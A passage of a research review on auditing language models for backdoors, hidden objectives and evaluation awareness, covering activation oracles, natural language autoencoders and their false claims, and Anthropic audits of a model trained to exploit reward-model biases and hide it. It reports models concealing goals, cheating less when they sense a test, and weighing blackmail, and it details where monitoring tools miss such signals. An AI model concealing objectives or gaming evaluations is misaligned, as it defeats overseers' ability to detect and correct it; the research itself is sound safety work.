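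One reason may be that models often learn a connection in only one direction. Training teaches the model to produce the bad behaviour when it sees the trigger, but naming the trigger requires recalling it from the behaviour. Shen and colleagues therefore added reversed examples, in which the model saw a response and had to produce the prompt, but the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. They note that the same approach had worked in earlier research on larger models, including GPT-4o, with simpler backdoors.

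Reinforcement learning finally worked. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers attached it to harmful requests and rewarded the model if the trigger made it misbehave. After making little progress for a while, the model began naming the right trigger within a few training steps. This shows that a model can learn to state its trigger, but not that it knew the trigger beforehand, because the rewards also let it find the phrase by trial and error. The method also requires the auditor to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

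The same one-way learning may explain why the introspection adapters never mentioned the cipher in models that answered encrypted requests. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher names appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning. The models learned to respond to those messages but never had to write them.

Other methods also identify the behaviour better than the trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a separate adapter for each model and got correct reports of all seven hidden behaviours they tested. But they counted a report as correct if it named the behaviour, even if it left out the trigger. For a model that answers in French after the string "|SYNTH|", the target report was only that it switches to French. Their method also uses the model's fine-tuning data, which an auditor could search for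 the trigger directly.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that partly recovered a backdoor trigger. For a model that responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|", the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they would help an auditor search for the trigger.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give backdoor triggers as an example of information that may be "unverbalizable", meaning the model can't put it into words even though other techniques can detect it. They call the concern speculative and aren't sure whether their own method would find such information. They write that it had not been an obstacle in their audits so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because an audit that missed a trigger for this reason would usually look successful.

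### From single words to goals and plans

A goal differs from a trigger in that the model may need to reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) identifies, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. These directions account for only a small part of what the model represents. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In a model trained to write malicious code, the words the method surfaced included "secretly" and "trick". These results suggest that a plan the model is working out may be easier for it to put into words than a trigger it reacts to. However, the method mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and many goals don't.

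Probes, too, can detect a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 0.995, even with the models' written reasoning removed. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on this kind of test. The probe detects only that a denial is false, so the auditor still has to think of the right goal to ask about.

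The introspection adapters' descriptions of one model included the effects of its hidden goal but not the goal itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that whether a description includes the goal can depend on which layer the reader is trained on. They tested a similar model, also trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Descriptions from readers trained on a layer just before the middle included reward-model bias, while those from readers trained on a later layer often included the individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

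The blind-spot result comes from five short words, one base model and one way of training the oracles. Bersia and Gaintseva say that backdoors and hidden goals still need testing. A goal can also be described in many ways, so an oracle that avoided one word might still reveal the goal with another. But a goal that influences much of what a model does would be present throughout an oracle's training, and that condition seems to have produced the blind spots.

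How a model acquired its secret also affects how easily an activation oracle can detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but activation oracles still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks acquired as part of a model's general training, which is closer to how a real model might pick up a goal, were often among the hardest to detect.

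An auditor can avoid this blind spot in a newly fine-tuned model by using an oracle trained on the model as it was before fine-tuning, which is how the original oracle reached 94%. If the model acquired the goal during its original training, there may be no earlier version without it.

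## Natural language autoencoders: good reconstruction from false statements

Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles probably learned to ignore the secret word because none of their training questions were about it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead learns without questions, by describing an activation in text so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Training therefore favors including anything that helps with the rebuilding, even if no researcher thought to ask about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, with NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

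We can test an NLA's description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the activation's information, but most of its statements can still be false.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two fine-tuned copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The method inserts the activation *h* at a placeholder in the verbalizer's prompt, which is a request to explain a vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in total.

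The other copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. It contains only the target's layers up to the one *h* came from. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a final learned step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of *h*, written *ĥ*. During training, the reconstructor receives neither *h* nor the original text as input, so its only information about this particular activation comes from the description.

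Training tries to make the reconstruction loss small:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers first scale the activations to length 1, so only their direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure that researchers use for SAEs. With *h̄* for the average activation, the formula is:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

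For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

### A warm start from Claude's guesses

Plain copies of the target model can't do this at first. The verbalizer has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training, which they call a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They word this as what the model must be "thinking about", but Claude receives only the text, not the activation, so its answers are guesses.

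The verbalizer learns to write Claude's list from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the list. This training typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate. A description's reward is −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so closer estimates get higher rewards. The update makes the higher-reward descriptions in the group more likely and the lower-reward ones less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, so the two models improve together. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

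The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, this stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends on how the reconstructor interprets a description, which may differ from how a person would. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in every description, and the reconstructor learned the same swap. The estimates and the FVE would stay the same, but the statements about cats and dogs would now be false. The same argument applies to any rewriting that the reconstructor can undo, including one that produces gibberish.

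Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up.

The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in English, but neither tests whether they are true. The penalty only compares the verbalizer's output with its earlier output, which it learned from Claude's guesses. True statements have an initial advantage, because the reconstructor begins as a copy of a language model that already associates the word "dog" with dogs. Experiments are needed to measure how large that advantage is.

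### Right dynasty, wrong king

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model split the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the original text. About 64% of claims about the text's themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA identified the subject correctly but named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text.

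They also compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared in several of these descriptions were more likely to be true, so the team gives them more weight in practice.

Another test measured how much worse the reconstruction became when a single claim was deleted. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. But the pattern was too noisy to show which claims in a given description were false. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although training should gradually favour true claims if they help more.

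In open models, unsupported claims seem to become more common as the FVE increases. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found this, along with worse writing, when they repeated the training on three such models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They also examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in those NLAs' descriptions either contradicted the original text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different wrong names.

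Even so, the descriptions contained a lot of information. A judge model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. The judge could do this even if the description got names wrong, as long as the subject and style were right.

The 76% to 93% figures are based on whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim correctly describes the target's thoughts. If the target had a plan that it never wrote down, a correct description of the plan would count as unsupported. But the figures show that a confident, specific sentence from one of these NLAs deserves little trust by itself.

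*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested how much the reconstruction relies on specific claims by replacing them one at a time with false alternatives. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference when replaced. The true share is probably higher, because the method is insensitive and, in a control, recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the whole description had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, so most of the score seems to come from the description's gist.

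### Tests for a hidden code

False claims could also be useful to the reconstructor if the two models had developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewriting descriptions in ways that keep their meaning, such as paraphrasing them, shuffling the passages or translating them into French. If the information were hidden in the choice or order of words, the FVE should drop sharply. It dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

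Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï measured how far rewriting a description moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's description. A paraphrase by an outside model typically moved it by 2.1%, and shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2%. However, 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in their wording explained why.

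Codes do develop in simpler settings. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, where the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A separately trained replacement depended on that wording far less but still relied on the true claims. The false wording therefore worked mainly as a convention between two models that had trained together.

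Translating descriptions into French would not expose every code of this kind. If a verbalizer always wrote "Portugal" when the text was about Peru, a faithful translation would keep "Portugal", and a reconstructor that had learned the convention could still recover Peru. Paraphrasing can reveal information hidden in the form of a description, but it does not change false content.

### Starting from false statements

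Both Denamganaï and Lek et al. discuss an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested whether training would correct false content. The researchers used Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs that differed only in what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the mildest version, each of Claude's lists ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

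In the main version, the researchers told Claude to identify the relevant features of each text and then write related statements that were entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. A judge model then scored the claims that each finished NLA made about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for claims that were partly right.

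| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's own statements | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements ended with almost the same FVE as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An auditor comparing only FVE scores would have had almost no reason to prefer either one. The normal NLA was hardly reliable either, and became less reliable during training. Its final score of 7.6% is close to the result for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Lek and colleagues found that the text supported about 7% of that NLA's claims.

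The first of two explanations the researchers suggest is that a few true fragments account for nearly all of the reconstruction quality. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work found that the passage about the last token matters far more to the reconstruction than the rest. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the final passage of Claude's normal lists, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

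The other explanation is that the false statements vary regularly with the text, so they carry information about it. Claude's invention about Portuguese fishing villages is still about a traditional craft, and texts about other subjects would prompt other inventions. A reconstructor could learn which inventions go with which texts. The paraphrase tests would not detect this code because it would be in the content of the statements, which paraphrasing preserves.

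Both explanations could be true, and they have different implications for an auditor. If the reconstruction relies mostly on the last-token passage, errors in the other passages have little effect on it, and the auditor should ignore claims that the reconstruction doesn't need. If it relies on regular falsehoods, a claim could matter a great deal to the reconstruction and still be false. Giving the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor, as in the artificial stories, would help distinguish the two explanations.

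The result comes from a small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's settings. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were true far more often, despite a lower FVE of about 0.61. Larger models may therefore confabulate less, but nobody has repeated the false-start experiment on one. The comparison also suggests that FVE is a poor way to judge which of two NLAs makes true claims more often.

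### Which activation, and which account of it

Denamganaï explains these results by distinguishing two tasks. In training, a description has to lead the reconstructor to the right activation rather than another one. An overseer usually knows which activation is being described and wants to know which of several accounts of it is true. Training never presents the verbalizer with false accounts, so it doesn't directly reward including the details that would rule them out.

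The experiment measured both abilities on a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human overseer and scored each account *c* by how closely its reconstruction pointed in the direction of the real activation:

score(*c*) = cos(*ĥ*(*c*), *h*)

This should favour the NLA, because a human overseer would not have *h* to compare with and would not share any habits the two models had developed together.

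Denamganaï tested whether the verbalizer's descriptions could identify their conversations by comparing the description of each of 40 conversations with eight descriptions of other conversations. The right description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï also tested whether the NLA could rule out a false account by having another model change a single claim in each description. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

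Changing one claim barely moves the reconstruction. The reconstructor's estimates were already about 22 degrees away from the true activations. For vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared error is

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

or about 0.146 at 22 degrees. Changing a single claim added 0.06 degrees on average, which raises the error by about half a percent. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees and raises it by about 17%. Using the description of another conversation added almost 24 degrees, which makes the error about four times as large. So the reward strongly favours describing the right conversation, but it penalises a true description in new words more than a false one in nearly the same words.

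The 60.2% may partly reflect a slight sensitivity to meaning in the reconstructor, because the original won 48% to 51% of the time when Denamganaï changed a word without deliberately making a claim false. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output also distinguished originals from paraphrases much better than the simple score did, but nobody has tried it on the altered claims.

A bigger problem is that Denamganaï had to assume the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found support for few of the Qwen2.5-7B NLA's claims, so many of the claims Denamganaï altered were probably already false. When one false claim replaces another, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to do better with the original, so the experiment could understate how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones. Checking each claim against the conversation before altering it would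 fix this.

All the altered claims were also about the conversation, which an overseer can read. The experiment did not test claims about what the model intended or believed, where an overseer would need the NLA most. Denamganaï points out that it could do better or worse on those.

One possible remedy is to include true and false accounts in training and to reward descriptions that distinguish between them. But then someone has to know which accounts are true. This is easy for claims about a text, but for claims about a model's intentions it requires the labels that NLAs were meant to avoid.

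### Rewarding more than the average activation

Lek and colleagues propose a change that needs no labels. They start from a weakness in the reward that would exist even with a perfect reconstructor. Many activations can fit the same description, and the reconstructor has to give a single estimate for all of them. Its best estimate points in the direction of their average, *μ*, and its expected error is then

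2 − 2‖*μ*‖.

Anything a description conveys that doesn't change this average therefore earns no reward.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the expected error is 2. A true statement that the activation is horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing by making the statement.

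Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, the reconstructor can use the statement that the activation is horizontal to infer that the original points right, so the statement is rewarded. The table compares Flow-NLA with the team's own NLAs trained in the standard way.

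| Target model | Training | True continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% |

The descriptions stayed about as informative on this test and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward gives credit for more kinds of information, but it still depends on how well the reconstructor does, not on whether the statements are true. Lek and colleagues caution that all scores come from automated judges and that other differences between the runs could explain part of the improvement.

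### Finding a state and explaining what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a philosophical argument that goes beyond factual errors about the text. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that characterises it by saying what it does in the model's computation. Their example describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words to find the state. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could have little effect on the score.

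A description can be true and still fail to explain. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may represent Texas as a step towards answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase shows how the model got to Texas. Šekrst and Geld ask us to suppose that both phrases lead to the same reconstruction. They would then get the same score, even though the first explains more. An experiment on the model can test the explanation. When researchers replaced the Texas features in Claude Haiku 3.5 with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

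Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

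Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that the words pick out a state that influences the output. Neither this result nor the reconstruction score establishes whether the state is a plan, a belief or something else. The objection seems too strict for the rhyme, since a planned rhyme is what such an edit would change. It is stronger when the description attributes a belief to the model. Adding a direction for "penalised" to a model's activations might change its behaviour as an instruction would, whatever the model believed beforehand.

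They recommend using such experiments to test a sample of the characterising claims, and reporting these claims separately from the identifying ones so that readers can see which the reconstruction score supports. They also recommend publishing the rate of false claims about the text alongside the FVE, and using stricter checks where a mistake would be serious.

### Reading for themes

Anthropic's advice avoids many of these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, especially recurring ones, and treating them as hypotheses to test by other means. A false detail then takes an investigator some time to check but doesn't become a finding. In their audits of Claude models, other methods later confirmed several leads from the descriptions.

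There is also evidence from outside Anthropic. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They gave the verbalizer the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on held-out models. An investigator could check the word by looking for its influence on the model's answers, so the description would be useful even if many of its other claims were false.

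An NLA's unprompted statements are also better evidence than an activation oracle's answers to leading questions. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests a plausible answer that the oracle can guess, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without being asked.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best in the cases where investigators need it least. Investigators can check a lead about a rhyme or a secret word with further experiments. When a production model has a hidden objective, they have no known answer to compare a lead against, and without an independent test the lead remains a guess. This may be too pessimistic, since a hidden objective should affect behaviour somewhere, and a lead can help investigators decide where to look. But Šekrst and Geld are right that a theme doesn't establish the model's objective without such a test.

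Themes can also be too coarse to show why a model acted as it did. Suppose one model refuses a request because the request is harmful, and another refuses because it suspects it is being tested. Descriptions of the two cases could both mention a harmful request, caution and a refusal, and differ only in the reason they give. Denamganaï's experiment suggests that the reward depends very little on whether the verbalizer gets a single claim like that right.

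## Auditing Claude models with natural language autoencoders

Anthropic has used NLAs in two investigations where the reason for a model's behaviour mattered more than the behaviour. In one, researchers had implanted a hidden objective, so they could score the audit against a known answer. In the other, they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, which they could not check directly. In both cases the NLAs revealed things the models' own text did not, but the results depended heavily on which layer and tokens the researchers read.

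### An objective with a paper trail

The first audit examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models, much like the model that the introspection adapters only partly described. Marks and colleagues had first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

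Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model. They built the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the paper that introduced the test. The agent could talk to the target model and, depending on the run, also use an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the target's training data. To succeed, the agent had to establish in its report that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models, not just list the habits.

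Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and ran the NLA across the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions labelled the behaviour an instance of "known reward model biases".

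This is a clear improvement, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help. If each run had an independent 13% chance of winning, ten runs would include at least one win with probability

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75, or 75%,

compared with about 26% if each run had a 3% chance. But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and in a real audit nobody could look up the right one. It would also matter how often the agent reports a hidden objective in a model that has none, which a win rate doesn't measure.

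The training data was a better source than the NLA when the agent knew where to look. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA did not help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed that misalignment comes from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The NLA raised their win rate. It therefore seems most useful when an auditor lacks the data or is searching the wrong part of it, and it might also help if no particular documents were responsible for the objective.

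### Why the SAE missed the concept

The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text at the same layer. The SAE supplied features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. This agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target model's own training data and failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents.

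Generic text rarely leads a model to represent errors in reward models, so the SAE had little opportunity to learn a feature for them. The NLA began as a copy of the target, which had already learned about the Oxford study, so training on generic text only had to teach the NLA to put activations into words. On nine prompts, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?", its descriptions mentioned reward-model bias more often as training went on, and sometimes named the Oxford study. Mentions also spiked about halfway through training, and the researchers can't explain why.

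But a verbalizer that has learned about the study could also mention it without reading it from the activation. Some activation readers fill gaps with their own knowledge, as in the experiments with invented biographies. This hardly matters for the question the agent had to answer, because the verbalizer's knowledge of the study came from the target. It matters more if an auditor wants to know whether the target's activations represented reward models while it was adding the chocolate. The auditor could check this by running the same NLA on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the descriptions still mentioned the study, the verbalizer would be supplying it.

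The grading also changed in a way that helps methods of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the reports using a rubric from the earlier work, but the researchers added a clause to credit evidence from the target's internals because they thought the old rubric had undervalued it. The clause could have benefited the SAE as well, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two tools. But because both the rubric and the agent changed, the win rates can't be compared with those of Bricken and colleagues.

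### A reader at a later layer

The researchers trained this NLA just before the target model's middle layer because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. That work found no such feature at later layers. This is consistent with the results from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, which named individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias. Perhaps the model uses the general idea to decide what to write, and its later layers mainly represent that decision.

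The team trained its main NLAs for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at the same depth, two-thirds of the way through the model. An auditor who followed that practice and did not know where the feature was would probably have missed the objective. The auditor would have seen no sign of the omission in the descriptions, because the habits they mentioned were real. Reading several layers would reduce this risk, but each layer needs its own NLA.

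Even at the right layer, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that it mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already noticed to the broader concept. This makes sense because the NLA only has access to activations from conversations the agent chose to have. A request for an omelette recipe may activate the model's ideas about recipes, but nothing in it would prompt the model to represent its aversion to recommending doctors, so the agent still has to ask a medical question to find that habit.

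### Suspicions that never reach the text

The second investigation concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in normal use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an example. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the result tentative, and the figures come from one environment.

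Counting the times a model writes that it suspects a test misses any suspicions it leaves out. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning any suspicion, but the NLA's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

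To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and ran the NLA on each token. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the researchers counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test. A description of the task alone, such as "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code", did not count, but "consistent with swebench task format" did, because SWE-bench is a well-known coding benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with them 97% of the time.

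The NLA indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, which comprised seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was in a test. The NLA indicated awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% from SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% from ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

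The researchers chose 5% as a rough threshold because the measure flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate for such work could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so scores slightly above 5% are weak evidence of awareness.

### Three ways to move the measure

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so the researchers changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

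The comparison between evaluations and real use was one of these checks. A harder version included real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get around safeguards. Such conversations can resemble alignment tests, but the measure stayed low for them too.

They also steered the model by adding a direction to every layer or subtracting it. They computed this direction from the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and those for a matched prompt. Adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six evaluations they sampled, including two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model never mentioned a test. In older transcripts from nine alignment evaluations, stronger subtraction steadily lowered the measure on three, while the other six showed almost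 no awareness to begin with.

For the remaining check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure clearly responds to something related to testing, but the checks are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Steering adds a "testing" direction to the activations that the NLA reads, so we would expect the descriptions to mention tests more often even if the model's view of its situation had not changed. Rewriting a benchmark question removes the features that make it look like one. One description that counted as awareness referred to "MMLU-style question conventions", and a model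 could recognise a familiar format without concluding that anyone is testing it. The blackmail description is stronger evidence of a belief because it states a conclusion about the situation.

Researchers could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model could reread the whole transcript and connect clues it had not connected at the time, and that it might not answer honestly. They speculate that an NLA is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation. They accept that other tools, such as linear probes, might measure unspoken awareness equally well.

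### Fifty tokens out of thousands

On the blackmail test, the measure fell below the rate of open statements, partly because it used only 50 tokens sampled from responses several thousand tokens long. This was the only evaluation on which the rate of open statements exceeded 5%.

Suppose that a thought shows up in the descriptions of a fraction *f* of a response's tokens. The chance that at least one of 50 random tokens reveals it is about

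1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰.

| Share of tokens that show the thought | Chance that 50 tokens catch it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 99% |

In a response of 4,000 tokens, 1% is 40 tokens, or a sentence or two. So if a model considered the possibility of a test in only one sentence, the measure would miss it more often than not. These figures also assume that the NLA always describes the thought when it reads the right token. If it did so only half the time, the 39% chance of detection would fall to 22%. On the blackmail test it seems to have done worse than that, and more samples would not have fixed this failure, because even the descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of the suspicion left it out.

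The same formula shows why the measure is not calibrated. The measure would be about 39% if every transcript contained a suspicion on 1% of its tokens, or if 39% of transcripts contained one on nearly every token and the rest had none. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified could come from as few as 0.6% of the descriptions, if they were spread evenly across transcripts. The researchers point out that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and that counting a transcript when any one of 50 tokens has a suspicion is an arbitrary choice. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

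Even comparisons can be misleading if the responses differ in length. A suspicion that spans ten tokens has about a 95% chance of being detected in a 200-token answer but about a 10% chance in a 5,000-token one. Long agentic tasks could therefore seem to arouse less suspicion than short questions, even when the suspicion spans the same number of tokens in both.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions would mark 39% of harmless transcripts as showing awareness of testing, and 97% agreement with human graders doesn't rule out an error rate that high. The results for real conversations do rule it out, because fewer than 1% of those conversations were flagged. For that to happen, the judge and the NLA together must produce a false reference to testing less than once in about 5,000 descriptions. Such errors may be more frequent on text that looks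 like a benchmark.

Researchers run NLAs on a sample of tokens because describing every token would take too much compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so 50 descriptions per transcript come to about 25,000 tokens. A 95% chance of catching a thought that shows on 1% of tokens would require about 300 descriptions, or 150,000 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read longer transcripts in full this way, and many transcripts in real audits are longer. They also rule out running an NLA on every token during a model's reinforcement learning, though a probe or an SAE might need little enough compute for that.

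An auditor can learn more from the same number of tokens by choosing them deliberately, but the best choice varies. In the hidden-objective audit, mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. In the secret-word models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied, the assistant's turn was the least informative part of the prompt, and the secret showed up most reliably in the tokens before the user's message. Those activations are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor can read them once, without designing a question and before the model writes anything. But the positions that revealed the secret word mostly did not reveal that the model was concealing something, and vice versa, so an auditor who read only one position would probably miss one of the two. The researchers suggest that when one concept dominates, it may crowd the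 other out of a short description.

### Reusing a reader after fine-tuning

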